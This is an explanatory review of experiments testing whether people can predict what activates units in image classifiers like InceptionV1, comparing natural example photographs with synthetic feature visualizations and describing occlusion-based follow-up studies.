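# Can people predict what activates a unit? Experiments with natural examples and feature visualizations

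## Units, activating examples and the idea of testing people's predictions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A common approach is to explain the network one part at a time. The researcher picks a part, finds the inputs that activate it most strongly, and infers from them what the part responds to. For example, if the top images for some part of an image classifier all contain dog faces, the researcher labels that part "dog faces".

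That inference can be wrong. Since 2020, researchers have run controlled experiments to test how far people can rely on it. Participants study inputs that activate some part of a network, then predict how that part responds to inputs they have not seen. Nearly all of these experiments use vision models, although researchers now also explain parts of language models by showing activating inputs.

### Units and activations

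Most of the experiments use convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer has a set of small filters. The network slides each filter across the image (or, in later layers, across the previous layer's output) and computes a number at each position. This number, the activation, is high where the local pattern matches the filter. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations, called an activation map or feature map. A channel is one filter's output over the whole grid, and a neuron is a single cell of that grid.

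To rank images by how strongly they activate a channel, one needs a single number per image. The usual choice is the mean over positions:

a(I) = (1 / HW) · Σ A[x, y]

Here I is the image, A is the channel's activation map for that image, H and W are the map's height and width, and the sum runs over all positions x, y. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses "unit" to mean this average. More broadly, a unit is whatever part of the network someone is trying to explain, which may be a single neuron, an averaged channel, or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons).

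Averaging discards information about where and how widely the channel responded. A strong response in one corner and a weak one across the whole picture can have the same mean.

### Two ways to show what activates a unit

The simpler display consists of natural exemplars, real inputs that activate the unit strongly. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) worked with InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. They resized and cropped ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to 224 × 224 pixels, fed them to the network and averaged the channel's activation map for each image. They then sorted the images by this average to find the maximally and minimally activating ones. They used activations from before the step that sets negative values to zero, so they could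 also rank the images at the bottom of the list.

The other display, feature visualization, needs no dataset. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the unit responds strongly. Because the network is differentiable, a program can compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeat. This is gradient ascent on the input. A general form of the objective is:

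I* = argmax over I of { E[ a(T(I)) ] − λ · R(I) }

T is a small random transformation of the image, such as a shift or a rotation, and E is the average over such transformations. R is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, and λ sets its weight.

Without T and R the method mostly fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article whose method the later experiments test, report that plain gradient ascent yields an image full of high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly and means nothing to a person. They suspect a close relation to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to fool a network. The remedy is regularization, any constraint that pushes the result towards more natural structure, and they describe three families of it:

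- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress legitimate edges.
- Transformation robustness keeps only patterns that still activate the unit after the image has shifted, turned or changed size a little.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that resemble a model of real data. The results look the most photorealistic, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

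Olah and colleagues relied on transformation robustness for their own images, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also searched in a rescaled pixel space, where high-frequency noise forms more slowly. Each image took 2,560 steps.

A single run produces one image, which is a problem if the unit responds to several kinds of thing. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize a batch of images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. For one channel in a middle layer, the single optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. Some images in the diverse set had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. They then checked this guess against photographs that activated the channel, one of which showed a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur. Later researchers ran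 a more formal version of this test, with participants and a score.

### The claimed advantage of synthetic images

Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing images is useful even when a dataset already supplies examples, because it separates what causes a unit's response from what merely correlates with the cause. They pair dataset examples with optimized images for several channels and ask, for instance, whether a channel that responds to photographs of baseballs is responding to stripes, and whether one that seems to respond to animal faces is responding to snouts.

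Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with dogs. Photographs of dog eyes nearly always show the face too, so the top photographs for an eye unit and for a face unit could look much alike. Gradient ascent adds to the image only what raises the activation (or what the regularization favors), so for an eye unit it should produce eyes without the rest of the face. If this is right, people who study synthetic images should predict the unit's behavior better than people who study photographs, which can be tested.

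Before anyone ran the experiment, there were reasons to doubt that synthetic images would help people predict what activates a unit. Regularization makes these images more like natural ones, and Olah and colleagues put dataset examples at the far end of the same spectrum, where images are realistic but the risk of misleading correlations is greatest. Images with the least regularization, at the other end, are unreadable. Zimmermann and colleagues add the mathematical point that knowing where a function reaches its maximum does not generally tell you how it behaves elsewhere.

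Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as natural exemplars did. When they stopped the optimization early, at the activation level of photographs, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The readable visualizations therefore correspond to activations well outside the unit's normal range. They could still help people predict the unit's normal behavior, but the causal claim is less obvious than it first sounds.

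Photographs also have an advantage, as Olah and colleagues concede, because a dataset contains varied examples at every level of activation, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme example.

### The complaint about intuition

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, objected to how researchers judged such displays. A striking picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding even if it misrepresents the network, and looking at more pictures does not fix this, since the researcher may pick the ones that fit. Leavitt and Morcos identified three assumptions that images of single units encourage: that the image represents the neuron's behavior, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron's behavior represents the network's.

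They borrow a counterexample to the first assumption from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. A method that computes the "optimal" input for this neuron may produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

Their cautionary example is the saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that supposedly drove a classification. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that resetting all of a model's parameters barely changed the maps that many saliency methods produced. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and edges look meaningful to people regardless of the model. In one test with people, saliency maps did not improve participants' predictions of a model's answers to questions about images, and in another they helped only weakly.

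Leavitt and Morcos asked for specific, falsifiable hypotheses, numbers instead of impressions, and controlled experiments with human subjects whenever a method is meant to inform humans. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar complaint, finding that causal methods more often involve falsifiable hypotheses but are still undermined by structural limitations.

Testing people's predictions addresses only the first of the three assumptions. Someone might predict a unit's activation perfectly even if the unit hardly matters to the network. Leavitt and Morcos cite studies that removed single units from trained networks. Some of these studies found that highly selective units were no more important than units with no clear pattern.

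### Forward simulation and forced choice

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the basic test forward simulation. A person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The paper also describes counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input and the output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Both tasks are simplified stand-ins for a real application, so a good score is evidence that the explanation is informative, but it doesn't show whether the explanation would help an engineer find a fault.

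Borowski and colleagues applied forward simulation to units inside the network, and describe their study as the first to test how well people predict intermediate activations. The explanation is a set of reference images, natural or synthetic, and the inputs are new photographs, called query images. People can't be expected to guess an exact activation value, so the experimenters ask them which of two query images activates the unit more strongly.

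This format is the two-alternative forced choice. Guessing gives 50% correct, which supplies a fixed floor. It also removes a difficulty with yes-or-no questions, where a cautious participant and a generous one may see the same evidence and give different answers because they draw the line for "strong" in different places. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, notes that the format is not quite as free of bias as its reputation, since participants often favor one of the two positions in a sequence. (The "binary forced choice" on Doshi-Velez and Kim's own list is a different exercise, in which people pick the better of two explanations.)

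### From percent correct to d′

Accuracy percentages are hard to compare near 100%. Going from 82% to 92% correct removes more than half the errors, whereas going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth. Psychologists often convert accuracy to d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, which models decisions under noisy evidence.

The model supposes that each query image gives the participant a noisy impression of how well it matches the references. For weakly activating images the impression follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For strongly activating images the standard deviation is the same but the mean is d′. The participant picks whichever image gives the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the chance of a correct answer is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal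 distribution. Turning this around gives:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(proportion correct)

Chance performance corresponds to d′ = 0. In the first comparison by Borowski and colleagues, participants were correct 92% of the time with natural exemplars (d′ of about 2.0) and 82% of the time with synthetic images (d′ of about 1.3). That difference of 0.7 is nearly twice the difference in d′ between 50% and 60% correct.

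The conversion is only approximate for the accuracies that these experiments report, which pool many people and units. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, advise combining data only across people with comparable sensitivity and bias, and the same problem arises with units. If participants score 99% on one unit and 65% on another, the pooled accuracy of 82% converts to a d′ of 1.3, but the separate d′ values are about 3.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.9. The value of d′ also depends on the query images, since a pair from opposite ends of the activation range is easier to tell apart than a pair from the middle.

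### Polysemantic units, sparse autoencoders and dashboards

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show a channel that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such a unit is hard to predict from any display of top examples, because a participant whose reference images happen to show only cats cannot know that it also responds to cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right parts to interpret and suggested looking at directions in activation space, though they admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful ones.

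A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one method for finding candidate directions. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. If h is the list of activations in some layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where the d's are the learned directions and nearly all of the coefficients f are zero for any given input. Researchers call each direction a feature, and its coefficient is the feature's activation. The hope is that a feature will respond to one kind of thing where a neuron responds to several.

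A feature dashboard is a page that shows one feature's activating examples and related statistics. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, with marks on the words where the feature is active. Like the photographs above, these passages are natural exemplars. A reader who names a feature after looking at them is predicting how the feature will respond to text that is not on the page.

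## Choosing the strongly activating image: natural against synthetic examples

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure how much the synthetic images by Olah and colleagues help people predict a unit's response. They included photographs only as a baseline, and were surprised when participants did better with them than with the synthetic images. The result appeared in both of two laboratory experiments, but the reason for it is much less certain.

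### A single trial

The participant sees three groups of images, all for the same unit. Nine reference images on the left activate the unit very weakly, and nine on the right activate it very strongly. Two query images, both photographs, appear between them. The participant has to pick the query image that activates the unit strongly, while the other activates it weakly.

Each query image has its own confidence scale from 1 ("not confident") to 3 ("very confident"), so participants choose an image and rate their confidence with one click. They have no time limit, but the software records how long they take. After they answer, a green box marks the correct image. Several participants, especially those with no background in neural networks, said this feedback helped them learn new strategies, so the scores partly reflect practice.

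The two queries are photographs in every condition, and only the references change. Participants see natural exemplars, synthetic images or, in a control condition, no references. The control tests whether participants can choose the correct query without references.

Lay participants were told, in a simplified explanation, that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues simplify the question further, asking which of the central images looks more similar to those on the right. A participant can therefore succeed by visual matching, without forming any idea of what the unit detects.

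To check that people were paying attention, the experimenters mixed in catch trials, in which one query was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

### Photographs from the two ends of the ranking

The experimenters wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, as an upper bound on how helpful the images are. They therefore ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how strongly they activated each unit, and took the photographs from the two extremes.

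A display with nine references on each side needs ten photographs from each end of the ranking, nine as references and one as a query. The experimenters wanted 20 different sets so that the results would not depend on a few particular photographs, which required 10 × 20 = 200 images from each end. They planned to sort each group of 200 by activation, split it into ten bins of 20, and give every set one random image from each bin. Every set would then cover the same range of activations, and the queries would come from the most extreme bins.

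Borowski and colleagues report in a footnote that a bug made the program step through the ranked list 10 images at a time instead of 20, so it used 110 images instead of the intended 200. They noticed the bug only after both experiments. The weakly activating query still came from the bottom 20 images, but the strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110.

These ranks are still very close to the top. Ranks 91 to 110 lie between the top 0.18% and the top 0.22% of the validation set, so the positive queries for a unit came from just 0.04% of the data. The negative queries came from a slice of the same size at the very bottom. Including the references, all the photographs for one unit came from 220 images, or 0.44% of the set. The bug probably made the task a little harder than planned, because the positive query usually activated the unit less than the references beside it did. It can't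 explain a difference between natural and synthetic references, since the queries came from the same ranks in both conditions.

An accuracy of 92% means that people can usually tell an image near the very top of the unit's activation range from one at the very bottom. It doesn't show how well they would do on the 99.56% of images outside this narrow slice. Later experiments found that accuracy falls when the queries activate the unit less strongly.

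The experimenters generated the synthetic references using the procedure of Olah and colleagues with its published settings, once to maximize the unit's mean activation and once to minimize it. They added the diversity term when they needed several images. They did not tune the settings to individual layers.

### Experiment I: ten experts and 45 units

InceptionV1 has nine modules, each with four parallel branches that differ mainly in the size of their filters. The experimenters drew one unit at random from each branch, for a total of 36. They added nine hand-picked units, one per module, whose synthetic images looked especially interpretable. Seven came from an overview by Olah and colleagues, and the experimenters chose the other two themselves.

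Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. Each judged all 45 units three times, with natural references, with synthetic references and with no references, and saw new queries each time. This gave 450 main answers per condition.

Participants were correct 92 ± 2% of the time with natural references and 82 ± 4% with synthetic ones (± two standard errors across participants). Without references they were close to chance, so they could infer very little from the queries alone. On the trials they got right, participants answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and were more confident. Their speed and confidence make it unlikely that they scored higher with natural references simply by taking more care.

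The error bars show variation between people, not how much the averages would change with a different sample of units, and the units varied a lot. For some units, all ten participants were right with both kinds of reference. These units tended to involve clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs against humans, or round things against angular ones.

Participants gave only four correct answers out of ten for the hardest unit in the synthetic condition, but nine out of ten for the same unit with photographs. These scores were reversed for the hardest unit in the natural condition. Ten answers per unit give a noisy estimate, as Borowski and colleagues point out. But if every unit had an 82% success rate, only about one unit in 270 would have four or fewer correct answers, so at least some of this variation is probably real. Natural references were better on average but may well have been worse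 for a few units.

The experimenters looked through the difficult units for common patterns. Some had very diverse reference images. Others seemed to respond to something with no ordinary name, or to a detail as small as an eye. For one unit in an early layer, the difference between horizontal and vertical stripes was clear in the photographs, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. For some units, the experimenters could not work out how participants had found the right answer.

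Participants did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones. Published examples of feature visualization usually show hand-picked units, so testing random ones might have put the method at a disadvantage. The improvement for hand-picked units was not significant in either condition alone (p = .59 for natural references, p = .18 for synthetic), but an analysis that pooled the two conditions found a small effect (p = .035). Even on the hand-picked units, participants scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images. With only nine such units, the comparison is weak evidence that selection has no effect, but it does count against the idea that synthetic images did worse because the sample contained too many obscure units.

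### Experiment II: expertise and the size of the display

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and covered 80 randomly chosen units from five of the nine modules. Participants saw either one or nine reference images of each kind, and either the maximally activating images alone or the minimally activating ones as well. The images were either natural or synthetic, which made eight conditions, and each participant did 20 main trials in each.

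The table gives the accuracies for the smallest and largest displays, with the first experiment for comparison.

| Experiment and display | Natural references | Synthetic references |
|---|---|---|
| I: nine maximal and nine minimal images | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| II: one maximal image | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| II: nine maximal and nine minimal images | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

Adding references tended to improve performance, more so with photographs than with synthetic images. Between the smallest and largest displays, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points with photographs and by 8 with synthetic images, and the gap in d′ between them grew from about 0.4 to about 1.1. In the second experiment, people did about as well with a single photograph as with a full display of 18 synthetic images.

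A possible reason is that one photograph contains much that is irrelevant to the unit. Someone who sees a dog on a lawn can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the grass or the color green. Nine photographs differ in most of these respects, which helps people separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it. Borowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, and people still couldn't rule out an irrelevant feature that appears in all nine photographs.

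The minimal images also helped. Three participants stressed their importance, and some used them to rule out the wrong query, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Experts and lay people saw the same images, and their performance did not differ significantly (p = .44). Expertise also did not significantly change the advantage of photographs (p = .53 for the interaction). Among experts, performance showed no consistent trend with knowledge of feature visualization. With synthetic references, the more experienced experts did worse in the first experiment and better in the second, but some of these subgroups contained only one person. Researchers could therefore recruit lay participants online for the later experiments instead of bringing specialists into a laboratory.

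With identical displays, accuracy for natural references barely changed between the experiments (92% and 91%), but accuracy for synthetic references fell from 82% to 72%. The nine hand-picked units in Experiment I can't fully explain this drop, because even if participants had judged all nine correctly, the other 36 would still have averaged more than 77%. The experiments also differed in their units, their participants, and how much practice participants had with each type of display. Natural references had the advantage in both experiments, but its size is less certain, since it was 10 points in one and 19 in the other.

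The experimenters also asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations of strongly activating photographs. Ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. In Experiment II, participants rated the images again at the end, and the average rose significantly for only one of the three units. So people could use the synthetic images to make predictions well above chance without generally finding them intuitive. *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), a dissertation that includes this work, describes feature visualizations as helpful and natural samples as also useful, sometimes more so.

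### Do photographs win because the queries are photographs?

Natural references have the same textures, lighting and composition as natural queries, and they may show the same kinds of object. A participant with synthetic references has to recognize in a photograph something that the references show in a distorted form. If participants are just choosing the query that looks more like the references, natural references give them an advantage that has little to do with how well those references explain the unit.

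Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two replies. First, researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so those are the right inputs to test. Second, the extra precision that advocates claim for synthetic images is an advantage here only if it helps people predict responses to photographs.

Both replies seem right as a defense of the comparison. It shows which display to use for predicting responses to photographs, at least for extreme cases. But the objection is about why photographs did better, and neither reply explains that. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and all of its top photographs show dogs in parks. A participant who looks for another dog in a park will usually be right but will learn almost nothing about eyes. The synthetic images might convey the eyes more accurately and still produce a lower score, because the shared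 surroundings are a good clue in this experiment.

In a later study, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel had participants match sets of natural exemplars to visualizations, in a task designed to establish an upper bound on what the visualizations can convey. They conclude that the visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units. Because the task didn't compare visualizations with photographs as explanations, an unfair advantage for natural references can't be behind the result. Participants still had to relate synthetic images to photographs, however, so that difficulty remains.

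Another possibility is that the synthetic images were not as good as they could have been. Borowski and colleagues expected the early layers to be easy with synthetic references, but they weren't. They suspect the diversity term and untuned settings contributed. Better settings might narrow the gap, but the experiments cannot show by how much.

### Activations far above those of any photograph

The two kinds of reference image also differ about tenfold in how strongly they activate the unit. A unit might respond to one pattern within its normal activation range and to a more extreme or somewhat different pattern beyond it. If so, an image that activates the unit far beyond that range could mislead people about how the unit responds to ordinary inputs.

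The obvious control is to compare natural and synthetic images at equal activation. Borowski and colleagues made low-contrast synthetic images by stopping the optimization early. They could have used these for the comparison, but they did not test them with participants.

If they had done so, people would presumably have scored badly, but the comparison would not have shown why, because stopping early both lowers the activation and makes the image illegible. The attempt does show that a unit can respond as strongly to a faint, meaningless pattern as to the photographs that activate it most.

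### Visualizations unrelated to ordinary behavior

A more radical explanation is that the synthetic images reveal behavior that occurs only with such images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that this is possible. They altered trained networks so that units kept their normal responses to photographs but their visualizations showed something unrelated. In one version, they could make the visualization of an InceptionV1 output unit show the Mona Lisa. Changing all the visualizations in that layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 almost identical without changing the network's accuracy. This second method relies on the activation gap, since the added computation stays inactive at the activation levels that photographs reach.

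Borowski and colleagues used a network that nobody had tampered with, so these demonstrations show only what is possible. Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether anything similar happens in an ordinary network, an unmodified InceptionV1. They used output units because it is known what these should respond to. The unit for "cat", for example, should respond to cats. If a visualization of that unit explains how the network recognizes cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats, activating similar units along the way.

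For each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then placed the visualizations on a scale set by photographs:

normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualizations of a class and photographs of that class, s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when they resemble them no more than photographs of different classes resemble each other.

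The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizzas were. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. Geirhos and colleagues object that the mismatch continues into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

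To test whether the visualizations failed only because they are unusual inputs, the same researchers recalculated the scale with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Pairs of same-class photographs from these datasets were still much more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs were, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though visualizations may differ from ImageNet photographs far more than either dataset does.

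Geirhos and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the human results, and it broadly fits them, but the argument has two gaps. The check covered output units for ten classes, whereas the participants had judged units inside the network. And nobody has shown that people do worse on the units whose visualizations fail the check more badly.

The same researchers found one connection between a unit's properties and human performance. They took 84 units for which a later experiment had measured how well people could predict the responses. Starting from each unit's top photographs, they used gradient ascent to increase the activation. If a unit is close to linear around these photographs, the gradient should keep nearly the same direction. People tended to do better on units whose gradient turned less over the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and performance).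 A broader measure, of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with performance, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### What an extreme can reveal about the rest

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a set of theorems that make precise the remark that a function's maximum says little about its other values. Suppose someone knows the inputs at which a unit f reaches its minimum and maximum, and the activations there. Without any further information, they can guess the midpoint for every new input and never be wrong by more than half the range:

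|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualizations can guarantee anything better. The proof relies on two simple functions of a single number, which both have their minimum at one point and their maximum at another. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between the points and then climbs. The other climbs immediately, reaches its maximum halfway, and stays there. The functions differ by their entire range at the halfway point, so anyone who guesses the value there from the extremes alone will be badly wrong about at least one of them. For the same reason, no one can even guarantee a correct guess about whether the value at a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

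The theorem is compatible with scores of 82% because it concerns guarantees over all possible functions. For every unit that a participant reads correctly, there is some other function with the same extremes that the participant would get wrong, but training may seldom produce such functions. The participants also had an easier task than the one in the theorem, because their queries came from opposite ends of the activation range. Whether trained networks tend to contain functions that people can predict from the extremes is an open question, but the human experiments are evidence that they often do, at least for inputs near the extremes.

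The theorem cannot explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because its limitation applies to both. Geirhos and colleagues note that it extends to a unit's top dataset examples, since two functions can share their ten highest points and behave quite differently nearby.

The processing check, by contrast, favors photographs, but almost by definition, because natural exemplars are natural images and the network processes them like other natural images. Passing the check doesn't make them a good explanation. Other researchers have shown that one can also manipulate a network's top photographs.

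### Which explanations the experiments can separate

Participants were attentive and could not work out the answer from the queries alone, so inattention and clues in the queries are unlikely to explain the gap. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images for both experts and lay people, on hand-picked units, and in all four display formats. Lack of training, unrepresentative units and too few examples are therefore unlikely to be the main reasons that synthetic images did worse.

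The remaining explanations all predict the same result. Compared with photographs, synthetic images look different to people, activate the unit far more strongly, and are processed along different paths through much of the network. Replacing one kind of reference image with the other changed all three at once. Some combination of them may well explain the result, but the accuracies don't show how much each contributes.

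Newer visualization methods could help, because they change some of these properties separately. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of photographs or image patches that strongly activate the unit, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. The network should therefore process the results more like photographs, and the 58 participants in the user study rated them well above older visualizations. But these participants judged how well an image matched a word or a set of image patches, or described the image in their own words. They did not predict responses to new photographs, and the study did not test natural exemplars as an alternative explanation. That comparison would be informative because the method uses natural exemplars to build its images.

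*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a prediction test of another recent method, MACO, which keeps part of the image's frequency content fixed at values typical of photographs. The test compared MACO with the older visualizations and with showing no images, so it too lacks a comparison with photographs.

The idea that participants rely on shared surroundings is easier to test, and the test requires no new visualizations. If both queries come from the same photograph and differ only in which part is hidden, the park and the lawn are mostly the same in each, so the participant has to know which part of the picture the unit responds to.

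## Predicting what an occlusion does to a unit

Comments from reviewers and readers of the earlier study, including Chris Olah, prompted Zimmermann and colleagues to run a test of this kind in 2021. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and predicted which copy activated the unit more strongly. Reference images raised their accuracy only a little, and synthetic images helped about as much as photographs.

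### From prediction to causal understanding

Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to test the claim in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. A person who knows the cause should also know how the response changes when part of that cause disappears. If the claim is right, people who study synthetic images should be better at predicting this change.

A participant can choose between two unrelated photographs without this knowledge by using the surroundings. With two copies of the same photograph, the participant has to decide, for example, whether a patch over a dog's head lowers the activation more than a patch over the grass.

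People could score well on this task without understanding what causes a unit to respond, by assuming that it responds to whatever is most prominent in the picture. The experiment therefore needs a group that sees no references. A low score is evidence against the references only if someone who knew the cause could have done better. The experiment can't measure how well such a person would do, because nobody has an independent account of what most of these units respond to.

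Doshi-Velez and Kim describe counterfactual simulation as a task in which people have to work out the change themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues instead gave people two ready-made changes to choose from, which made it practical to collect thousands of answers.

### Two patches on one photograph

Nine reference images appear on the left of the screen. A photograph that activates the unit very strongly appears on the right, with the two partly covered copies below it. Participants pick a copy and rate their confidence, as in the earlier experiments. Their instructions are to pick the image a machine would favor more, with no mention of units or activations.

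The patch is a 90 × 90 pixel square filled with the average color of the pixels it covers. Its side is 40% of the image's width, so it hides about 16% of the image. A program tries every position and records the unit's activation for each. One copy of the image has the patch where the activation is lowest, and the other, which is the correct answer, has it where the activation is highest. The two patches may overlap.

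The experimenters tested 18 units of InceptionV1, one from each of two branches in each of the nine modules. Borowski and colleagues had used the same units in their first experiment. The photographs came from a random half of ImageNet's training set, about 600,000 images. For each unit, the 20 images that activated it most were the queries, and the next highest were the references.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked for two possible problems with this design. The query and its natural references rarely had the same ImageNet label, so participants were probably not matching object categories. The network's top five predictions for the covered and uncovered photographs agreed in 97.8% of cases, so the patches are unlikely to have made the photographs so strange that the network processed them abnormally. However, agreement at the output is only indirect evidence about a unit in an early layer.

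### Five groups of participants

Each participant saw only one kind of reference, so that other researchers could later add a new kind without repeating the whole experiment. The five conditions were:

- Synthetic: nine feature visualizations, made with the diversity term.
- Natural: nine photographs that strongly activate the unit.
- Mixed: five photographs and four feature visualizations, since researchers often look at both together.
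- Blurred: the same photographs as in the natural condition, with everything blurred except one square of the same size as the patch. The experimenters placed this square where it kept the activation highest, so it pointed to the part of the photograph that mattered most.
- None: no references.

The participants were 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practiced in blocks of four trials, with feedback, until they got a whole block right. The group without references did not have to get a block right, because the trials had no obvious answer for them. Participants then did 18 main trials, one per unit, mixed with three easy catch trials, all without feedback.

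The experimenters fixed five exclusion rules before collecting data. A participant had to pass the practice within five attempts, get at least two catch trials right, choose each side of the screen at least once, spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, and take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. Both minimum times were lower for the group without references. The experimenters reposted the task until each condition had 50 people who passed. The results come from these 250 of the 323 workers, who gave 900 main answers per condition.

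The study's two first authors also completed every trial in every condition, to estimate the best that people could do. They scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, even though they had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times. Crowd workers took longer to answer when they had references to study, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

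### How much the photograph gives away

The table gives the accuracies of the crowd workers and of two simple rules that ignore the references.

| Participants or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic references | 67 or 68 ± 4% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred references | 66 to 67% |
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: keep the more varied region visible | 63% |

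The figure for synthetic references is 68% in the published abstract and 67% in the results section and on the project page. The group without references differed significantly from each of the others, and no other difference was significant. Participants' d′ was about 0.6 with synthetic references and 0.4 without references. Given the error bars, the advantage of synthetic images over no images is about 7 ± 5 points. The experiment could also have missed a difference of a few points between synthetic images and photographs, in either direction.

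In the earlier matching task, people without references had been close to chance. Here they were right 60% of the time, so the query photograph must contain clues of its own. Zimmermann and colleagues tried four rules that people might be following:

- Keep the center visible, because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle.
- Keep the main object visible. Three of the researchers judged by eye which patch hid more of it.
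- Keep the more varied region visible, as measured by the standard deviation of the pixels under each patch. A patch of blue sky is unlikely to matter much.
- Keep the region visible that people would look at most, according to DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where viewers direct their gaze.

The second and third rules did best, at about 63%, so people with references beat a rule that ignores the references by only about four or five points.

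Even that margin depends on how one scores the rule about objects. In about a third of the 180 photographs, the researchers could not settle on a main object, and the analysis replaced unclear judgments with coin flips. It also scored each researcher separately and averaged the results. A majority vote among the three would have been right 70 ± 2% of the time, more than any group of crowd workers. This suggests that a careful judgment about what the picture mainly shows helps at least as much here as a set of reference images, although pooling the crowd workers' votes would probably have raised their scores too.

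The rules work because the network learned to classify objects and the queries are the photographs that activate each unit most. In these photographs, what the unit responds to is often part of the main object. A researcher who correctly predicts that covering a dog will lower a unit's activation may have relied on the photograph alone.

Uncertainty about where to look in the references is unlikely to be the main reason they helped so little. A top photograph normally doesn't show which part of it activates the unit. The blurred references largely made this clear, but people did no better with them. Participants may have been unable to tell what the nine sharp squares had in common, or to find it in the query. Blurring also removes context that might have helped them recognize what a square showed.

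### Agreement, units and the size of the effect

Two people can have the same accuracy and still answer quite differently. To compare individual answers, Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of trials on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their choices were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. All kappa values were at most 0.40. If both people choose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of trials.

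Participants agreed most with the rule based on predicted gaze, so their choices resembled those of a model that had no information about the unit. They agreed with each other somewhat more when they saw unaltered photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images. Participants who saw only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent, perhaps because people are less used to interpreting such images and draw different conclusions from them.

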